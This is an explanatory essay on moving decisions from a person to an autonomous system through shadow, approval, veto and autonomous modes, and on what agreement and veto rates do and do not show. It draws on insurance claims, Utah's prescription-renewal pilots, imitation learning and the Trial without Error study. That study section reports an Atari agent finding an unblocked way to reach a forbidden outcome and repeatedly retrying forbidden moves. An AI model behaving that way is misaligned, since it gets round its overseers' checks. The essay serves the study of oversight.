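# Training an autonomous decision-maker on a person's decisions and vetoes, and what the veto rate shows

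## From human decisions to autonomous ones: the stages and the terms

An organisation can hand a person's decisions over to a machine in stages. The machine first learns from the person's decisions. It then proposes decisions or carries them out, while the person can still veto them. Finally, the organisation removes the veto and the machine decides alone. Versions of this arrangement exist in aviation, air defence and, in the US state of Utah, the renewal of medical prescriptions. The last step is hard because organisations usually justify it by arguing that the person has almost stopped using the veto.

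For example, suppose a claims officer at a travel insurer decides 1,000 small claims a week, such as for a suitcase that arrived two days late or a dentist's bill in Lisbon. She either pays a claim in full or refuses it, and in a normal week she pays 900 (90%) and refuses 100. Her employer wants a system to take over these decisions.

The system has to learn a policy, which is a rule that maps a case to a decision. (To avoid confusion, the customer's insurance policy is better called the contract.) People don't need to be able to read the rule. It may consist of millions of numbers inside a neural network, and the only practical way to find out what it does with a claim may be to run it on that claim.

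### The four modes

In shadow mode the officer still decides every claim, and any claim she does not act on stays in the queue. The system reads the same file and predicts her decision, but the prediction has no effect on the claimant. Each claim yields a matched pair, her decision and the system's prediction. Because she decides without seeing the prediction, the pairs are a fair test of whether the system can anticipate her. They do not show how she would behave with a machine's proposal in front of her, or how claimants would behave if they knew a machine was deciding.

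In approval mode, the system recommends "pay" or "refuse" for each claim, and nothing happens until she consents. A claim she never opens stays undecided. The system records each proposal, whether she consented, and perhaps her reasons if the software asks for them. Her workload may not fall much, because she still has to open all 1,000 claims, which leaves 2.4 minutes for each in a 40-hour week. Her answers also mean something slightly different from before, because agreeing to a proposal differs from reaching the same decision unprompted.

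In veto mode the system acts unless she stops it. Suppose its decisions appear on her screen at nine in the morning, and the payments and refusals go out at five. The record reliably shows her judgement only where she vetoed a decision. Where she didn't, she may have read the claim and agreed, skimmed it, or never opened it.

In autonomous mode the system acts and no person reviews each decision, so her silence is no longer evidence of anything. The handover is the step at which her employer removes her veto over each decision. After it, the data consist of the system's own decisions and any feedback on them, such as appeals, complaints and, if the employer pays for an audit, its findings. Complaints are more likely to reveal valid claims that the system refused than invalid claims that it paid, because a traveller who received money for an invalid claim has good reason to keep quiet.

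### Consent and exception

If the officer doesn't respond to a machine decision, approval mode blocks it and veto mode lets it take effect. The two modes can look alike on the screen, since both show her a list of decisions with a button beside each. If she falls ill for a week when 1,000 claims are due and nobody covers for her, in approval mode the claims pile up, claimants start telephoning, and her manager learns of the problem by Tuesday. In veto mode the system settles all the claims on time, and the week's record shows no vetoes, just as it would if she had read every file and found nothing wrong.

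Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, call the first arrangement management by consent and the second management by exception. The terms have long been used in cockpit design, and one aircraft can combine both arrangements. Under management by consent, the Airbus A320 will not begin a programmed descent from cruising altitude until a pilot enables it. Modern flight management systems otherwise work by exception, flying the entire programmed route unless a pilot changes it.

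Which default is safer depends on how much harm a delay would do. A week's delay on a claim for a suitcase is a nuisance, but an incoming missile leaves no time to wait, so the Patriot air-defence system offers a choice of modes. A psychologist who first worked with the Patriot in the late 1970s, writing for CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, calls it "very much an operator-in-the-loop system" in its semi-automatic mode. In its automatic mode it can engage a target unless the crew intervenes, so the crew has to be alert at exactly the right moment. After automated Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, an American general described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom, followed by one minute of panic", according to Breaking Defense.

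### Ladders of automation

Ranking such arrangements by degree began with work on underwater robots. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control remote submersibles and their mechanical arms, especially semi-autonomous machines supervised by a person. Their report introduced a widely used ten-level scale. At level 1 the person does the whole job. From level 2 to level 4 the computer contributes more to the choice, from listing options to selecting an action, but the person still decides whether to act. At level 5 the computer carries out its chosen action if the person approves. At level 6 it notifies the person of its next action in time for them to stop it. From level 7 upwards it does the whole job, and the levels differ mainly in whether the person hears about it afterwards.

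Approval mode is therefore level 5 and veto mode level 6, so consent and exception are one level apart. Shadow mode has no level of its own. To the claimant it looks like level 1, although the system is learning throughout. The scale describes how a person and a computer divide a job at a given moment, but gives no rule for moving from one level to the next.

Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, make the same complaint about more recent scales and propose one that a system is meant to move up. Their system starts by only observing. It then drafts outputs in a sandbox, where a supervisor reviews every one before it takes effect. Next it produces drafts for real use, which a person must approve. Finally it acts independently under continuous monitoring, and a person steps in only for exceptions. The system's stage is set separately for each skill, so a claims system could settle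 claims for late suitcases alone while still submitting medical bills for approval. Each promotion requires evidence of competence and a recorded human authorisation, so the system cannot promote itself.

Utah uses stages like these with real patients. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, a state agency that can temporarily relax rules for companies with new AI products, has an agreement with Legion, a company whose system renews existing prescriptions for psychiatric drugs such as common antidepressants. For the first 250 requests, a doctor must review the case before the prescription goes to the pharmacy, and the system and doctor must agree more than 98% of the time, which allows at most four disagreements. For the next 1,000 requests, doctors review the decisions afterwards, and the required agreement rises to more than 99%, or at most nine disagreements. After that, doctors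 check a random sample each month.

| Mode | If the person does nothing | Level in Sheridan and Verplank | Tier in Weber and Taneja | Stage in Utah's Legion agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow | The case waits for the person | 1 | Observe-only | None |
| Approval | The action does not happen | 5 | Sandbox and draft | First 250 requests |
| Veto | The action happens | 6 | None that matches exactly | None |
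| Autonomous | The action happens | 7 to 10 | Autonomous | Next 1,000 requests, then monthly samples |

The third row has a gap because a doctor who reviews a renewal after it has reached the pharmacy can report a mistake, and perhaps telephone the patient, but cannot prevent the renewal. In the terms used for the claims officer, Utah's plan goes straight from approval mode to autonomous mode with an audit. The handover comes after request 250, while doctors are still reading every file.

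An earlier Utah agreement, with a company called Doctronic, covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) describes an opening phase in which doctors review the output for the first 250 patients, whereas Fortune (2026) reports 250 renewals for each category of medication, which could be many more. Progress through the stages has been slow. About three months after the launch, the state reported that every request still needed a practitioner's authorisation. In July 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that doctors were still reviewing all refill orders, though the company expected to move to full automation soon.

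### Prediction, competence and trust

These stages produce several numbers that are easily confused. The agreement rate is the share of cases in shadow mode where the system correctly predicts the person's decision. If it predicts 950 of the officer's 1,000 decisions correctly, the agreement rate is 95%. The reviewer is whoever supplies the decisions the system learns from or has the power to refuse, and a veto occurs when the reviewer refuses a proposal or stops an action. The veto rate is the share of the system's proposals or actions that the reviewer vetoes, so 30 vetoes in a week of 1,000 claims make a veto rate of 3%. The mode behind the figure matters because an unanswered proposal in approval mode is not yet a decision, whereas an unanswered action in veto mode goes ahead and counts as not vetoed.

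The error rate is the share of the system's decisions that are bad by a stated standard, whether or not anyone notices. For the travel claims, the standard might be the verdict of a senior auditor who has the contract, the complete file and plenty of time.

The agreement rate measures how well the system predicts the officer's decisions, and it can be high even if the system never reads a claim. If she pays 900 of 1,000 claims, a policy of paying every claim will agree with her 90% of the time. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) guards against this by having the company report its agreement with doctors separately for requests the system accepts and requests it denies. A similar breakdown by the officer's decisions would show that the policy agrees with her on all 900 claims she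 pays and none of the 100 she refuses. The overall rate is most misleading where refusals are rarest. If doctors would approve 99 of every 100 renewals, a system that approved everything would probably clear a 98% threshold.

The system's accuracy depends on whether it decides each claim correctly, which is different from how often it agrees with the officer. Suppose the auditor finds 50 of the officer's 1,000 decisions wrong, an error rate of 5%. A system that agreed with her perfectly would repeat all 50 mistakes. The system with 95% agreement differs from her on 50 claims, and because there are only two options, exactly one of them is right each time. If the 50 disagreements fall on her 50 mistakes, the system makes no errors. If they all fall on claims she decided correctly, the system repeats her 50 mistakes and adds 50 of its own, for an error rate of 10%. In general, if her error rate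 is *h* and the rate of disagreement is *d*, the system's error rate on the same cases is between |*h* − *d*| and *h* + *d*. The agreement rate can't narrow that range, so someone has to review the disagreements and judge who was right.

Utah has made a start by asking, in its draft agreement, for adverse health outcomes to be reported separately from agreement between clinicians and the system. Doctronic has also used a published scale of medical risk to analyse the cases in which its system and the supervising clinicians differed. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's public page on the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, gives the results as ranging from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". This is more informative than a bare percentage, but the company did the analysis itself, and examining disagreements cannot reveal cases in which doctor and system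 made the same mistake. According to Stanford Law School, there were no plans for an independent evaluation of performance after deployment.

Trust is the officer's willingness to let the system's decisions stand without checking them. It can rise or fall while the system stays the same. She may open every file for a month after a newspaper reports one embarrassing refusal, and may check fewer after a few months without incident. Since she can only veto decisions she examines, the veto rate depends on her trust as well as on the system's errors. Anyone who takes a low veto rate as proof that the system is competent is assuming that her trust was deserved.

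### Why the scheme is attractive

The scheme still has advantages over the obvious alternatives, which are to write the rules by hand or to switch on a finished system without knowing whether it will work.

The employer does not have to write down the goal. The contract may promise payment for delays outside the traveller's control, and the officer knows from years of files whether an overslept alarm after a cancelled flight counts, though she might struggle to put that knowledge into words. A system can learn it from her decisions. Weber and Taneja emphasize such tacit knowledge, but they concede that many different accounts of a professional's method will fit any finite set of observations. Their trial offers modest support. A language model graded the system's answers at 0.717 on average when the system only looked up passages in a professional's material, and at 0.957 after they had turned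 that material into structured guidance. The trial used 40 to 60 prompts per condition, reported no human grades, and did not test promotion from one tier to the next. It also relied on a six-part rubric that, by their account, comes out of sessions with the professional, so somebody did write down a good part of what counted as good work. The insurer would likewise have to state a standard to measure the system's error rate, even though it can train the system without one.

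The insurer can also extend or withdraw the machine's authority over each kind of claim as evidence accumulates. For example, it can let the machine settle claims for late suitcases in June, keep medical bills in approval mode for another year, and take the suitcase claims back if complaints rise.

Mistakes are likely to be most numerous early on, when they do the least harm. Suppose the system has learned to refuse any claim with a receipt in a foreign language. In shadow mode this does not affect claimants, and the fault shows up as a cluster of disagreements with the officer. In approval mode the officer sees the first few proposals, rejects them and calls the engineers. New doctors are treated in a comparable way. Experts who spoke to The Philadelphia Inquirer did not oppose prescribing by AI, but they wanted it to meet standards like those for doctors, who go through years of testing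 and training before they get a licence.

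## Learning from the choices a person makes

The simplest way to build the travel insurer's system is to treat each of the officer's past decisions as the right answer for that case and train a model to give the same answers. Engineers call this behaviour cloning. It is the most common form of imitation learning, in which a model learns from an expert's example. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) points out that an expert can often demonstrate good behaviour easily in fields where it is hard to write a formula that rewards it.

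### Behaviour cloning

Suppose the insurer has kept a year of the officer's work, about 50,000 claims. An engineer first chooses the model's inputs for each claim, such as the length of the delay, the amount, the receipts and the claimant's letter. Each file is labelled with the officer's decision, "pay" or "refuse". The model processes a file and outputs a probability that she paid. If the output is 0.8 and she did pay, the training program records a penalty of −ln(0.8), or 0.22. If she refused, the penalty is −ln(0.2), or 1.61. The program then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to reduce the average penalty, and repeats the process over the files many times. Afterwards the engineer picks a cut-off, say 0.5, above which the system pays. The engineer also keeps the last two months of claims out of training, because only files left out of training can be used to test whether the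 model has learned a policy or memorised individual decisions.

The model learns what the officer decided, not whether the claim was valid, and it can learn only from what the file contains. If she phones airlines to check claimants' stories but doesn't record the calls, two files that look identical can have opposite labels, and even the best possible model can only estimate the probability of each decision.

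The method also assumes that the system will get the same sort of cases as the officer did. This is roughly true for small, separate claims. A system that decides differently from her on one claim in 1,000 does so about once a week, and that decision doesn't change which claims arrive later.

### When one mistake leads to the next

Driving is different because each decision changes the next case. A model that steers slightly too far left puts the car where the expert driver never put it, so the recordings contain no example of how to get back. The model's next steering decision is then more likely to be wrong too.

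*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the standard statement of the problem. A task lasts *T* steps, with a penalty between 0 and 1 at each step, and ε is the probability that the clone departs from the expert's action in the cases the expert encounters. The clone's total penalty can then exceed the expert's by as much as *T*²ε. If the clone matches the expert in 99.9% of those cases (ε = 0.001) and the task lasts 100 steps, the excess can reach 100² × 0.001 = 10, a tenth of the largest possible total.

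The square arises because a longer task has both more chances of a first mistake and more steps left to spoil afterwards, and these two quantities multiply. If a driver has a 0.1% chance of a mistake at each step, and the first mistake puts the car in a ditch for good, the chance of going off the road within 100 steps is about 9.5%. A car that goes off does so about halfway along on average, so the expected number of spoiled steps is 4.9. That is about half the bound, but 49 times the 0.1 mistakes expected from multiplying 100 steps by 0.1%.

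Ross and his co-authors proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The expert first demonstrates the task, and the engineer trains a clone. The clone then performs the task, and the expert says what she would have done in each situation it reached. The engineer adds these answers to all the earlier data, trains a new clone, and repeats. The training data therefore come to include situations that the clone's mistakes create, along with how the expert would recover from them.

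The extra cost under DAgger grows with *uT*ε, plus a fixed term that doesn't depend on the length of the task. Here ε is the error on the situations that the clones reach, which may be harder than the expert's own, and *u* is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If a mistake affects only one step because the expert can recover at once, *u* is 1 and the part that grows with *T* is 0.1 in the example, against 10 for plain cloning. If recovery takes five steps, that part is 0.5. On the road with the ditch, where even the expert can't recover, *u* approaches 100 and that part approaches 10, the same as for plain cloning.

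So DAgger helps only where mistakes are recoverable. It also needs an expert who will label cases on demand, a number of training rounds that grows roughly with *uT*, and a type of model that can fit the expert's answers across all the situations collected. The proof further assumes a strongly convex, bounded penalty function and guarantees only that one of the successive clones is good, so the engineer has to find it by testing. The most awkward requirement is letting an imperfect clone act. That is harmless in a racing game, which Ross and colleagues used for one of their tests, but on a public road it needs a person who can take the wheel.

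Some insurance work is sequential in this way. A traveller who falls seriously ill abroad may send in forty bills over six months, and accepting a doubtful diagnosis on the first can make the other thirty-nine look routine. In shadow mode, the system sees only the sequences that the officer's own decisions produced. To collect the data DAgger needs, the insurer would have to let the system handle all the bills for some illnesses and ask the officer what she would have done with each one. Her vetoes supply some of this information, but only for the decisions she objects to.

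The case for DAgger is weaker than the *T*² figure suggests. Foster and colleagues proved that the number of demonstrations a clone needs can grow only in proportion to *T* if it is trained with the logarithmic penalty used above instead of a simple count of mismatches. That matches what DAgger achieves when mistakes are recoverable. Their result requires an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, one rule that applies at every step, and a class of models that contains the expert's rule. They show that quadratic growth can return when the expert's choices vary in the same situation. They still think asking the expert for corrections probably helps in practice, for reasons that current theory explains poorly.

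Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* addresses the difficulty by having the expert try to decide in a way that the system can copy. The claims officer, for example, might stop judging a delay by the tone of the traveller's letter and start asking for the airline's written notice. The system usually acts alone, but sometimes, at random or when another model flags a possible error, it pauses while a person decides the same case without seeing the system's choice. An evaluator model then guesses which decision came from the person, and training rewards the system when the guess is wrong. The proposal is a sketch without experimental results, but hiding the system's choice keeps the comparison fair, as it does in shadow mode.

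### How much agreement is worth

In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction for empty agreement, such as the 90% that a system earns by paying every claim. It is now known as Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance if two deciders each kept their own overall rate of paying and refusing but ignored the files. For the system that always pays, *p*ₑ is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. The observed agreement is also 0.9, so kappa is zero. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1.

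| System | Matches on her 900 payments | Matches on her 100 refusals | Agreement rate | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays everything | 900 | 0 | 90% | 0 |
| Refuses 100 claims at random | about 810 | about 10 | 82% | 0 |
| Refuses 100 claims, 75 of them hers | 875 | 75 | 95% | 0.72 |
| Refuses 50 claims, all of them hers | 900 | 50 | 95% | 0.64 |

If doctors deny 1% of prescription renewals and a system denies a different 1%, the two agree 98% of the time. But kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, is slightly below zero.

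Kappa still counts every disagreement as equally serious. The last two systems in the table have the same agreement rate and similar kappas, but the first refuses 25 claims that the officer would have paid, and the second pays 50 that she would have refused. That difference would matter to an insurer choosing between them. *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (2025) makes the same point about software permissions. Two general-purpose language models matched 66% and 67% of 14,682 decisions by users about whether to give an app access to their data. When the models received information about each user, they denied access more often and were less likely to allow what the user would have denied, which is the most serious kind of error for security.

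There is also a limit to how closely a model can match a person's decisions, because people are inconsistent. The insurer could measure this inconsistency by slipping 200 old claims back into the officer's queue. If she has a settled view of every claim but departs from it at random 5% of the time, through tiredness or a misread date, her two sets of decisions would match only 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²). A perfect model of her settled views would match either set 95% of the time, so it would agree with her more often than she agrees with herself. No model could beat 95% on new claims except by luck, because nothing in the files predicts her lapses. If a vendor reports 99% agreement with such an officer, the most likely explanation is that her decision has leaked into the data, perhaps through a payment code that she enters afterwards.

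### Predicting a particular person

Most of the recent large tests of how well language models predict individuals use survey answers rather than professional decisions. That makes them an imperfect guide to a claims system, but they show how much the choice of comparison matters.

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) have updated their study with a 2026 model, Claude Opus 5.5. They interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, had them fill in surveys, and asked the model to predict answers it had not seen on the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire about attitudes and living conditions. With the interview and the other survey answers in its prompt, the model was right 72.8% of the time. Always giving the sample's most common answer was right 59.3% of the time. When the participants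 retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their earlier answers 79.5% of the time.

Researchers often divide a model's accuracy by this retest figure, a practice that *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes. The result here is 0.92, but always guessing the most common answer, which uses no information about the individual, scores 0.75 on the same measure. The model closes about two-thirds of the gap between that guess and the person's own consistency, which is a more informative measure.

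The model made no such progress on choices with money at stake. The participants also played five economic games, in which they decided, for example, how much of a sum to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, predictions from the model with the fullest information were off by 0.29 on average. Predicting the average choice for everyone was off by 0.28, and the participants' own repeat choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21. Park and colleagues attribute the failure to the model's tendency to predict more rational, money-maximising play than people show. They suggest that interviews may capture people's values without showing how people act on them when incentives change.

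In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) reported weaker results even for predicting attitudes. They gave models each person's answers to more than 500 questions and tested the models on 164 new outcomes in 19 studies. Their accuracy score, which gives partial credit for near misses, averaged 0.748. Random answers scored 0.629, and a model given only 14 demographic facts scored 0.746. Across people, the correlation between predicted and real answers was about 0.20. The models captured roughly how Americans answer in general, but rather little of how individuals differ. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) likewise warns, based on tests with personality questionnaires, that a low average error does not by itself show that predictions are individualised.

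Training a model on people's behaviour helps it predict their choices. Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, trained a model called Chiron on more than a million recorded choices and answers. Across 29 kinds of question, it predicted 50.4% of individuals' withheld answers, against 39.3% to 41.8% for three leading general models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. In four domains left out of its prediction training, its accuracy fell to 39.1%, though it still ranked first in each. Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Centaur*, collected 261,551 decisions from 591 people who each did several psychological tasks, and found that a person's choices in one task help predict their choices in another. The improvement was often small. When their model predicted choices involving risk or delay from an unrelated kind of task,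 its average penalty was 0.720, against 0.735 for an ordinary language model of modest size.

The insurer's position is better than these figures imply, because it would predict an officer's claims decisions from thousands of her earlier ones. Past behaviour in the same task is the most useful evidence, as Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) found in *Words or Deeds?*. They had eight language models predict each move of 42 people who played a repeated game in which they could cooperate with an AI agent or betray it. Given the record of earlier moves, the models ranked a randomly chosen cooperative move above a randomly chosen betrayal 80% of the time. The figure was 70% when the models had only the players' conversation with the agent, and 79% when they had both.

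The conversation did change which errors the models made. In rounds where players announced what they would do, overall accuracy was 73% without that round's conversation and 74% with it. But adding the conversation raised accuracy from 76% to 95% when players kept their word, and lowered it from 65% to 17% when they broke it. An engineer who gives a claims system both the officer's decisions and her written account of her method should check the claims where the two conflict.

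Some people's decisions are also much harder to predict than others'. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) built a separate model of each user's permission decisions. The models did well overall, but accuracy was only 49.0% for one user whose willingness to share data varied widely across domains. Average accuracy across a claims department could likewise hide an officer whose decisions are predicted poorly.

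### Models that beat the person they copy

A perfect copy of the officer would repeat her mistakes, but psychologists found in the 1960s that an imperfect copy often makes better decisions than the person it was modeled on.

In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) used judgments from 29 clinical psychologists, who had each read the personality-test profiles of 861 psychiatric patients and rated how likely each patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a linear formula that predicted the psychologist's ratings from the test's 11 scores, without using the patients' actual diagnoses. Even so, 86% of the formulas matched the diagnoses better than the psychologists they were fitted to. The average correlation with the diagnoses was 0.31 for the formulas and 0.28 for the psychologists. When Goldberg fitted each formula to only a tenth of the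 patients and compared it with its psychologist on the rest, the formula was still more accurate 72% of the time.

A formula that uses a psychologist's weighting of the scores has a correlation with the truth of *G* × *R*ₑ. *R*ₑ measures how well any linear formula can predict the diagnosis (0.46 here), and *G* measures how closely the psychologist's weighting resembles the best weighting (0.68 on average). Their product is 0.31. To get the psychologist's own correlation, this is first multiplied by how well a linear formula predicts their ratings (0.77 on average), which leaves 0.24. Valid insight that a linear formula could not express adds about 0.05, for a total of about 0.29. The formula does slightly better because the psychologist's inconsistency lowered their accuracy by more than this insight raised it.

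The formula removes noise and keeps bias. If the claims officer is harsher on days when she has slept badly, a model that reads only the claims can't reproduce this, so it decides each claim as she usually would. If the file includes the time of her decision, though, a flexible model may well learn that she is harsh on Friday afternoons. And if she always distrusts handwritten receipts, the model will too, without the occasional lapse that led her to approve a valid claim. Removing noise produces the favourable case in the earlier range for the system's error rate, in which the system disagrees with her mainly where she was wrong.

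Goldberg found an exception that fits this explanation. When he averaged all 29 psychologists' ratings of each patient, the average scored 0.35 and a formula fitted to it scored 0.33. Averaging had already cancelled most of the noise, so the formula had little left to remove.

Two other studies suggest that a model of people's past decisions can do better than the people themselves. Bowman (1963), in *Consistency and Optimality in Managerial Decision Making*, fitted equations to managers' past decisions about production and staffing, on the theory that experienced managers are more erratic than biased and would do better by following their own average rule. Dawes (1971), in *A Case Study of Graduate Admissions*, modelled the decisions of the committee that admitted psychology students to the University of Oregon, using applicants' test scores, grades and the quality of their undergraduate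 college. The committee's ratings correlated at 0.19 with the faculty's later ratings of the students, while the model's correlated at 0.25.

These gains are real but small, and better options existed in both settings. In Goldberg's data, a simple formula developed from actual diagnoses scored 0.44, well above the typical model of a psychologist and slightly above the best one. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes returned to the admissions data and reported that weighting the three measures equally produced a correlation of 0.48, almost twice that of the model that copied the committee's weights. The committee had looked at the right measures but weighted them badly. An organisation that knows how its past decisions turned out should therefore train on those outcomes as well as on the decisions. This is difficult because it usually knows only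 some of the outcomes.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

The Oregon faculty could rate only the students whom the committee had admitted, so nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have done. Computer scientists call this the selective-labels problem, because the person's choice determines which outcomes enter the data. Behaviour cloning avoids the problem during training because it needs only the person's decision, which every case has. But the problem returns when someone asks whether a system that departs from the person's decisions is better or worse.

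Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, studied bail decisions in New York City. After an arrest there, a judge decides whether the defendant goes home or to jail until the case is heard, and the law requires the judge to consider the risk that the defendant will not return to court. The court learns whether a defendant would return only if the judge releases them. The researchers trained an algorithm on released defendants to predict who would fail to appear. When it recommends releasing a man whom the judge jailed, the judge may have noticed something in the courtroom that the file omits, such as a threat or a family that had plainly given up on him. Released men with similar files could then be a poor guide to what he would have done.

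The researchers get around this by using the fact that some judges are more lenient than others although they see similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 850 of 1,000 defendants and a stricter one releases 750 of a comparable 1,000. The researchers start with the lenient judge's 850, whose outcomes are all on record, and let the algorithm choose 100 of them to jail. That leaves 750 released, the same number as under the stricter judge, so the researchers can compare the two groups' records of missed court dates without guessing what any jailed defendant would have done. This method can test whom else to jail, but not whom else to release.

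The algorithm chose better than the stricter judges did. In a broader simulation that required estimating some of the missing outcomes, Kleinberg and colleagues found that it could cut failures to appear by up to 24.7% without changing the number of people jailed, or cut the number jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing failures to appear. They also built a model of the judges' decisions, as Goldberg had done with psychologists, and it too outperformed the judges. Whatever the judges were responding to beyond the file seems to have been mostly noise. Still, a judge may care about things other than missed court dates, such as whether a defendant would lose a job or the care of a child, and releasing a defendant for such reasons counts as a mistake in a comparison based only on missed court dates.

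An insurer can check its past decisions more easily than a court can, because whether a suitcase arrived two days late does not depend on whether the officer paid the claim. An investigator can take a sample of the claims she refused and a sample of those she paid, and find out which were true. Nobody can find out whether a man who was kept in jail would have come back to court.

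## Learning from vetoes

Once the claims system starts proposing decisions or acting on them, most of the new evidence about the officer's judgement comes from her vetoes. A veto shows that she found one decision unacceptable, but not what she would have done instead, how bad she thought the decision was, or which earlier step led to it.

For small claims, the engineer can work out what the officer would have done. The system can only pay or refuse, so if she vetoes a payment, she would have refused the claim, and the engineer can add it to the training data with that label. Longer claims are harder to label. Suppose a traveller injures an ankle while skiing and sends in nine medical bills over three months. For each bill, the system can pay in full, pay part, refuse, or ask for the traveller's medical records. It pays the first eight. The officer vetoes payment of the ninth, €600 for physiotherapy,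 because she has noticed that the first hospital letter mentions an old fracture. The contract excludes injuries that predate the trip. Her veto rules out only one of the four options for the ninth bill. The system's mistake was to pay the first bill without asking for the records, but the log would look the same if she had thought €600 was too much for physiotherapy.

A missing veto is even weaker evidence. Suppose 50 of the system's 1,000 decisions in a week are wrong, and the officer vetoes 30 of them, along with 10 of the 950 that were right. A decision she vetoed then has a 75% chance of being wrong (30 out of 40). A decision she let stand has a 2.1% chance (20 out of 960), compared with 5% for a decision picked at random. If the engineer treats her vetoes as corrections and her silence as agreement, the training data will contain 30 wrong answers (the 20 mistakes she missed and the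 10 good decisions she overturned), down from the system's original 50. But if she opened no files that week, the engineer would be training the system on all 50 of its mistakes.

A takeover is more informative than a veto alone. If the officer stops the payment and then handles the bill herself, the log records what she did instead as well as her objection. A test driver who grabs the wheel likewise shows how to get the car out of trouble. But taking over requires more time and skill than pressing a stop button, which anyone who can recognise a bad decision can do.

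### A machine that learns to veto

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to use a person's vetoes to train a system that takes over the vetoing. The method is for reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Such an agent normally has to cause a disaster, often many times, before it learns to avoid it. Here, a person watches the agent, blocks any catastrophic action before it takes effect and substitutes a safe one, and the agent receives a penalty. The software records every action the agent tries and whether the person blocked it. A neural network called the blocker learns from this record to predict which actions the person would block. Once it does well on examples kept out of its training, it replaces the person for good.

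The researchers tried this on three Atari games. Two of the researchers acted as overseers for about four and a half hours while the game ran slowly. They chose what counted as a disaster in each game. In Pong the agent must not let its paddle near the bottom of the screen, in Space Invaders it must not shoot its own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner it must not lose a life on the first level. A player can avoid all of these at the last moment, so the overseers needed no skill at the games. Saunders later said in *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020) that checking whether an action is safe is often easier than specifying the best one.

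Without an overseer, agents caused more than 10,000 disasters in each game. With the scheme, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders. The Pong blocker stopped an agent that the researchers had trained to seek out the forbidden zone. In Road Runner, the death rate fell from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001, a reduction of 98%.

An earlier Road Runner blocker had failed. Dying at the right moment in that game sends the player back to repeat part of the first level, where the agent could earn more points than on the second. The blocker stopped the agent from dying in the usual way. But after about 16 million frames, the agent found another way to die, by running along the very top of the screen to the corner and waiting there for the Coyote. This probably looked unlike anything in the blocker's training data, and deaths rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight. The researchers spent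 20 minutes correcting wrong labels among the 20,000 training frames and retrained the blocker, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

The agent never became safe by itself either. Even after mastering Pong, it attempted a forbidden move about once in 100 games. Saunders and colleagues concluded that once the agent rarely tried forbidden moves, it rarely received the penalty, and it forgot what it had learned as training continued. The attempts stopped only when the researchers froze the agent's learning and made it always choose its top-rated move. An organisation that keeps training a system after removing the veto could have the same problem.

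The most serious obstacle was labour. The time a person must spend watching is

*C* = *t* × *ρ* × *N*

where *t* is the time needed to judge one action, *N* is the number of catastrophic actions that the blocker needs as examples, and *ρ* is the number of actions the person has to watch for each catastrophic one. In Pong, *t* was 0.8 seconds, *ρ* was 166 and *N* was 120, which comes to about 4.4 hours. But once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, *ρ* rose to about 100,000. If the researchers had started with an agent that good, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days of continuous watching. They estimated at least a year for Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms in which the disaster would be walking off a ledge.

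Vetoes therefore take longer to collect as the system improves. If a blocker for insurance claims also needed 120 examples, an officer who vetoed 30 claims a week would supply them in four weeks, while one who vetoed a single claim a week would need more than two years.

### Learning from takeovers

In DAgger, an expert labels the situations that an imperfect clone gets into, which is awkward for a human driver. Either her steering has no effect on the car, or control switches back and forth between her and the clone, so the car responds oddly to her steering and her corrections get worse. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) lets the driver take control whenever she thinks the car is heading for trouble and keep it until she chooses to hand it back. Only her actions during these takeovers are added to the training data for the next clone.

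The tests used a two-lane road with parked cars roughly every 30 metres, first in simulation and then with a real car and simulated obstacles. Each method started from the same clone, trained on 10,000 of the driver's actions, and then added about 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger reduced collisions and road departures faster and more steadily than DAgger or plain cloning. By the last round, the driver had to intervene so little that they supplied fewer than the planned 2,000 corrections.

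Kelly and colleagues also used the timing of the driver's takeovers, instead of an engineer's guess, to set a warning threshold for the finished system. Their clone consisted of several networks, and strong disagreement among them suggested that the situation was unfamiliar. They recorded the disagreement at each takeover and set the threshold to the average of the last quarter of the readings, which came from the best-trained clones.

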